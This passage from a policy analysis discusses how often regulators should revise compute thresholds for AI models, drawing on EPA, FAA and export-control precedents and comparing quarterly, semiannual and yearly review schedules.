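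The Environmental Protection Agency used to assemble a new team for each air quality review, and staff left other projects in a rush to meet each deadline. From about 2006 to 2009, the agency moved to a standing group of officials and outside scientists who follow the research continuously. The agency still changes a standard at most about every five years, but staff told Bennear and Wiener that the reviews now work better. A standing group could also shorten the delay for AI thresholds, because much of the evidence would be ready when a review began.

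These reviews sometimes changed what the agency measured. For particulate pollution, it first limited total suspended particles, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5 micrometres, as evidence grew that smaller particles do more harm. Congress had funded a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews. An AI regulator would need similar freedom to replace training compute with a better measure, and funding for research into whether one exists.

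McCray and colleagues excluded programmes that changed rules without gathering new evidence, and those that gathered evidence without changing any rules. AI thresholds could fail in either way. For a while, the United States changed its limits on computer exports every six months, but auditors repeatedly found the supporting analysis inadequate. California has the opposite arrangement. A department assesses the state's definitions every year but can't change the threshold, so the definitions will stay the same if the Legislature ignores its recommendations.

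All five successful programmes deliberately separate the people who assess the evidence from those who set the rule, which makes it harder to adjust the evidence to suit a decision. California also separates these roles, so its arrangement could still work if legislators regularly acted on the department's advice.

Officials can also learn from requests for exceptions. The Federal Aviation Administration treats many similar waiver requests, for example from drone operators, as a sign that a rule is out of date. The European Commission could do the same when providers argue that their models pose no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP. If it accepted many such arguments for models trained with similar amounts of compute, it would have good evidence before the next scheduled review that the threshold was too low.

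This research barely covers reviews as frequent as AI researchers want. Bennear and Wiener list 23 legal provisions with fixed review intervals, the shortest of which is one year. The laws usually include no reason for the interval, and officials at the White House office that oversees regulation said there was little evidence on which to choose one. The Federal Open Market Committee, which McCray and colleagues suggest studying, meets about eight times a year to set American interest rates, but it has a large permanent research staff and doesn't need anyone else's approval to act.

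In their slides *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener base the choice between a formula and a review partly on whether regulators already have enough data to write the adjustment into the rule. For AI, regulators have reasonable data on the long-run growth of training compute but much weaker data on efficiency. That favours a review for a threshold that tries to hold capability constant, and a formula, if one is used at all, for a threshold that follows the largest training runs.

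### Quarterly, semiannual and yearly schedules

The comparison below assumes that the regulator changes the threshold at every review and that each review takes four people six months. It also assumes that the regulator projects growth well enough for each new threshold to cover exactly ten models on the day it takes effect.

| | Quarterly | Semiannual | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered on the last day, if the number above a fixed threshold triples each year | 13 | 17 | 30 |
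| Same, if the number only doubles each year | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Average number of changes during a project of 5 to 18 months | 1.7 to 6 | 0.8 to 3 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Staff time per year | 8 person-years | 4 person-years | 2 person-years |
| Reviews in progress | Two at all times | One at all times | One for half the year |
| Longest wait for a company timing a run around a change | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
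| Precedent | None among the 23 provisions | US computer export limits, 1999 to 2001 | Four of the 23 provisions |

A quarterly schedule is hard to justify. It keeps the number of covered models only slightly steadier than a semiannual schedule does, but takes twice the staff time and makes twice as many changes. Officials would also have to start each review before they had seen any effect from the last two. Quarterly changes would be easier to justify if officials could cut the whole process to a month, but the EU's objection period alone normally takes three months.

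Whether to review every six months or every year depends on how fast the number of models above the threshold grows. If it triples each year, yearly reviews would let it exceed the top of the JRC study's target range of 10 to 20 models by half, while six-monthly reviews would keep it within the range. If it only doubles, yearly reviews are just frequent enough. Public evidence since mid-2025 suggests that the largest training runs are growing more slowly, although secret runs could change that conclusion.

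A regulator could commit to a review at least once a year, and hold one sooner if the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled since it last set the threshold. If that compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the early review would come after about five and a half months; if it grew twofold, the doubling would coincide with the annual review. For a threshold that might have to fall, the regulator could keep the same schedule but give longer notice of any decrease, since it would give some companies new duties.

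The trigger depends on knowing how large the biggest runs are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the compute rules it examined rely on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. If companies reported late or underestimated their compute, the trigger might not start a review when it should. The yearly review date would then limit how long the mistake lasted.
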